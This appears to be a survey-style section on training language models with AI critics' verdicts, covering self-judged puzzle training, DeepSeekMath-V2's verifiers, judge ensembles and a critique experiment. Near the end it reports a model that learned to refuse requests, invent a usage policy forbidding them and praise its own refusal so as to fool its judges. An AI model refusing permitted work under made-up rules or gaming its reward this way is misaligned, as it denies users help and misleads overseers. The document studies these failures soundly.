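In the earlier sections, verdicts were used to select or block finished answers without changing the model. A developer can also train the model on these verdicts, which makes it more likely to write the kinds of answers its critics accept. A wrong acceptance then does more damage because it also affects later answers.

Suppose 10% of a model's answers are correct, 89% contain ordinary errors, and 1% contain an error that its critics never notice. The critics accept 90% of the correct answers, 10% of those with ordinary errors, and all of those with the unnoticed error. Each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by the rate at which the critics accept it, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

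| Rounds of training | Correct | Ordinary errors | Unnoticed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| 1 | 48% | 47% | 5% |
| 3 | 87% | 1% | 12% |
| 10 | 78% | 0% | 22% |
| 22 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 50 | 5% | 0% | 95% |

Training first removes the errors that the critics catch, then slowly replaces correct answers with the error they miss. Real training methods are more complicated, but they push the model in the same direction. Collecting more verdicts on each answer would not help, since no critic ever reports that error.

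### Learning from answers that pass a vote

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, measured how far a model can improve using only its own verdicts. They tested this mainly on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out who is who. Every puzzle has a known solution, so they could also train the same models on true labels and compare the results.

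The model writes eight answers to each puzzle and judges each answer 16 times. At a threshold of 0.6, an answer counts as correct if at least ten of the 16 verdicts accept it and as wrong if at least ten reject it. The researchers discard the remaining answers. They then pair accepted answers with rejected ones and train the model to favor the accepted ones.

In a second version, the model revises rejected answers for up to four rounds in response to its own critiques. Each training pair consists of a rejected answer and the accepted revision that followed it.

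The models were trained on puzzles with two or three people and tested on puzzles with two to eight. The table shows their accuracy in per cent, using the best threshold for each Gemma model.

| Model | Before training | Own verdicts | Own verdicts, with revision | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |
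| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.3 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 30.6 |

Raising the threshold discarded the answers on which the verdicts were most divided, which made the remaining labels more accurate but left fewer training pairs. The 12B model scored 48.0% with a threshold of 0.5, 51.1% with 0.6, and 47.5% with 0.8, which is no better than before training. The 1B model lost accuracy at every threshold except 0.8. Finding the best threshold required an answer key, so the table slightly overstates the method's performance.

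The generalization gap in the title is the difference on the test puzzles between training on a model's own verdicts and training on true labels. Qi and colleagues put it at 8 to 13 points for the 4B model, but the 53.3% they compare against came from two rounds of training on true labels, the second on puzzles with four or five people. With equal training, the gap was 5.9 points after one round and 8.5 after two. The gap also appears on easier puzzles. After one round, it was 7.5 points on puzzles of the size used in training and 3.9 on those with six to eight people.

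True labels were most useful in the second round. The 4B model also reached 53.3% when it used its own verdicts in the first round and true labels in the second. In the reverse order, it reached at most 48.0%.

The best self-critique result in the study came from the 12B model with revision, which scored within a point of training on true labels. However, the researchers did not combine revision with true labels, so the comparison doesn't show that the model's verdicts were nearly as good as true labels.

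### Why poor verdicts still helped

The 4B model improved considerably even though its verdicts were barely better than guessing. In a sample of 50 correct and 50 wrong answers, it accepted 26 of the correct ones and 21 of the wrong ones. These rates imply that when it accepts only one answer from a pair of one correct and one wrong, it accepts the correct one about 60% of the time. Training combines many such pairs, so random mistakes partly cancel out. For the 1B model, the corresponding rate is about 52%, which may be why it gained so little.

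Training also improved the verdicts by a large margin, though the sample is small. After one round, the 4B model accepted 31 of the correct answers and only 9 of the wrong ones, which raises the 60% to about 88%.

On 60 Knights and Knaves answers, the accuracy of a single verdict from Gemma 27B ranged from 68.3% to 90.0% depending on the prompt. Taking a majority of three verdicts changed accuracy by at most 1.7 points.

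Training the model on its own verdicts mostly made it more likely to give correct answers it could already find. After three rounds, the 4B model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, but coverage over 32 attempts rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. On MATH500, coverage stayed at about 94%.

The gains were smaller when the researchers trained on OpenThoughts3, a collection that includes proofs and science questions whose answers can't be checked automatically. The 4B model gained 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 on TabMWP, a set of problems about tables, and lost 0.2 on GSM8K. Doubling the training data to 40,000 pairs lowered accuracy on two of the tests. The researchers suggest that the model could not tell sound reasoning from plausible mistakes on open-ended questions, but they couldn't check this because they had no true labels for these prompts. All of the tests had answer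 keys, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model's proofs improved.

### DeepSeekMath-V2 and its trained critic

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to criticize proofs accurately, then used its critiques to train a model to write proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) started with 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a random sample of the proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed).

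The verifier writes a critique and gives a score. If the mathematicians' score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier's reward is 1 − |s′ − s|. The reward depends only on the scores, so a verifier could earn the full reward for correctly rejecting a proof even if the flaw it cites doesn't exist.

To prevent this, mathematicians also rated a set of critiques, and the team used the ratings to train a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws are real and whether they justify the score. The team multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were no less accurate. But the team used the meta-verifier both to train the verifier and to measure its improvement, so part of the rise may come from critiques that earn higher ratings without being better.

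*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) shows why it matters to check a model's reasons as well as its verdicts. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of flawed proofs, but only 55.1% with an explanation that matched the experts' account of the error. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored highest on this stricter measure, at 55.8%.

The proof writer also learns to assess its own work. Before this training, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. It now writes a proof followed by a critique of that proof, and its reward is

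0.76 · (the verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 · (accuracy of its own score) · (the meta-verifier's rating of its critique).

A flawed proof that scores 0 earns 0.24 if the model gives it a 0 and explains the flaw well, and nothing if the model gives it a 1. A correct proof with an accurate self-critique earns 1.

However, the formula measures honesty against the verifier's score. If the verifier wrongly gives a flawed proof a 1, the model can earn the full reward by also calling it correct, but only 0.76 by giving it a 0 and pointing out the flaw. The verifier therefore has to improve along with the proof writer.

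### How much human grading it took

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find. Shao and colleagues therefore developed an automatic way to label new proofs.

1. The verifier writes several independent critiques of a proof.
2. For each critique that reports a flaw, the meta-verifier judges several times whether the flaw is real, and a majority decides.
3. If enough of the critiques with the lowest score survive this check, the proof gets that score.
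4. If none of the reported flaws survives, the proof gets a 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

The majority vote applies only to whether a reported flaw is real, which is easier to judge than whether a whole proof is correct. A few critics can therefore still expose an error that most of them miss, which is the main strength of the any-flaw rule.

Automatic labels replaced human ones entirely in the last two rounds of training. Before that, people provided the first proof scores and all the ratings used to train the meta-verifier, and they reviewed proofs with the help of model critiques. The team says the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments but gives no figure. It also doesn't say how many proofs and critiques the mathematicians graded, so the amount of human work is unknown.

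Later projects needed less human grading. *ProofVerifier* (2026) cut annotation work more than 12-fold by using agreement among several models, with people auditing the labels, though errors that the models share could still get through. *LeanPRM* (2026) used no human annotation. It translated 10,634 proofs into Lean and used the results to label 152,005 steps, although a faulty translation can still produce a wrong label. It then trained verifiers that read ordinary prose, and these outperformed verifiers trained on human-labeled data on four of five benchmarks.

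### Results with 64 checks per proof

For the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 writes 64 proofs and critiques each one 64 times, which makes 4,096 critiques before any revision. It keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight critiques, preferably ones that report flaws. It then writes one revision for each proof-critique pair. The search ends after 16 rounds or when a proof passes all 64 checks.

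Requiring a proof to pass all 64 checks is practical only if the critic either rarely invents flaws or repeats the same mistakes from check to check. If each check wrongly rejected a correct proof 5% of the time, independently of the others, only about 4% of correct proofs would pass all 64. With a 1% error rate, about 53% would pass.

Mathematicians graded the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 73.8% on the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American university contest in which the best human score was 90. Proofs have no answer key that a program can check against, so these results are good evidence that self-critique can work without one, provided experts can grade examples for training.

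It is harder to say how much accurate critiques contributed. DeepSeek's model was far larger than those in the Knights and Knaves study, and the team did not report training the same model with an untrained critic. The closest comparison is NVIDIA's test of acceptance rules on olympiad proofs. The version trained on examples of proving and checking accepted far fewer flawed proofs than the general release, but it also rejected far more correct ones. DeepSeek's meta-verifier is meant to reduce such false rejections.

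### Answers that fool every judge

When there is no answer key, a model can learn to exploit its judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, to stand in for the standard of quality. They trained smaller judges to imitate it, then trained other models using the smaller judges' scores as rewards. When the smaller judges gave a score immediately, the trained models' rewards kept rising while gpt-oss-120b's scores for them fell.

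A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained with judges that reasoned before scoring, learned to refuse requests, invent a usage policy that forbade them, and add an assessment praising its own refusal. These judges had seemed to solve the problem, since gpt-oss-120b also gave the trained models high scores, until the researchers read the answers. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training and preferred the Llama model's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time in creative writing. A panel of all these judges would probably have approved of these answers too.

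Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers can turn up such tricks even without training. If one answer in a thousand contains a trick that makes every judge give it the top score, the best of ten answers will contain the trick 1% of the time, and the best of a thousand will contain it 63% of the time. The best-of-N formula for code assumed a random choice among accepted answers, so success leveled off as N grew, but when the highest-scoring answer is chosen, success can fall.

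Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a limit on how much this kind of search can exaggerate quality. Suppose a panel's average score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus an error with variance v. Under their assumptions about how the errors are distributed, the expected exaggeration in the best-scoring of K answers is at most

√(2 · v · ln K),

plus any error that is the same for every answer to the question. A larger panel reduces v, but only down to the part of the error that the judges share. If each judge's error has variance 1 and the correlation between judges is 0.5, v cannot fall below 0.5. The limit is then the same for an unlimited panel choosing among 1,024 answers as for a single judge choosing among 32. Squaring the number of answers cancels the entire benefit of adding judges.

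They also prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. If every judge adds two points for length, the scores are the same as if longer answers really were two points better. Low disagreement therefore doesn't guarantee quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends testing whether a trick that fools one judge also fools the others, instead of relying on their agreement.

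The main experiment used GSM8K, which has an answer key. A very small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and five reward models scored them. About 37% of the 120 test problems had at least one correct answer among the 32. Averaging the five scores picked a correct answer 10.0% of the time, while the reward model that had done best on other problems did so 7.5% of the time. Compared with the average result for a single reward model, the averaged score clearly reduced score inflation but picked a correct answer only 2.8 percentage points more often. No other way of combining the scores was reliably better than a plain average.

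On open-ended prompts, the researchers could not tell whether a panel helped. They used two other models' scores as a substitute for true quality, but on these prompts the two models tended to disagree about which answers were better. Their scores had a correlation of −0.21, compared with 0.42 on GSM8K.

### Fifty solutions against fifty critiques

A critic that argues against each answer may protect a judge from being fooled. The research group Arcadia Alignment tested this in a 2026 experiment published on the forum LessWrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, read each solution with a critique and estimated the probability that the solution was correct.

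The researchers could use these scores to strengthen either side or both, by picking the solution out of n that the judge rated highest, the critique out of m that lowered the judge's rating most, or both. The problems came from LiveCodeBench (programming), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) and miniF2F (formal proofs in Lean), where a program can check solutions.

Without a critic, picking the solutions that the judge rated highest raised accuracy by about 20 points on the grid puzzles but lowered it on the programming problems. Scoring each solution by the judge's average rating across its 50 critiques prevented this drop and also helped on the Lean proofs. Picking the strongest of ten critiques instead of averaging over ordinary ones added almost nothing in any of the three domains.

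A follow-up analysis posted in the comments compared two ways of using extra critiques. Averaging the judge's ratings over many critiques had a large effect on accuracy, while using only the most damaging critique had very little effect in most settings. The any-flaw rule succeeded on proofs, but the critics in this analysis were told never to concede that a solution was correct. They therefore attacked even correct solutions, and the most damaging critique may just have been the most persuasive.

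One of the group's examples supports this explanation. A program had to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a tree with N arms of length M, starting from the center, and its formula was wrong. A weak critique tested the case of two arms of length 1 and calculated 6 steps, which matched the formula. The strongest critique calculated 4 steps for the same case and concluded that the formula was wrong, and the judge's estimate of the probability that the program was correct fell from 59% to zero. The true answer is 5, because the walk reaches one end in one step and then needs four more on average to reach the other. Both critiques had miscalculated, and the strongest critique's mistake happened to support the right verdict.

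The experiment used only ten programming problems, and the researchers could not rule out a modest benefit from stronger critiques. Sampling also can't show every effect that training might have, because it picks the best solution to each problem separately, whereas training could teach a model one trick, like the invented usage policy, that works on every problem.
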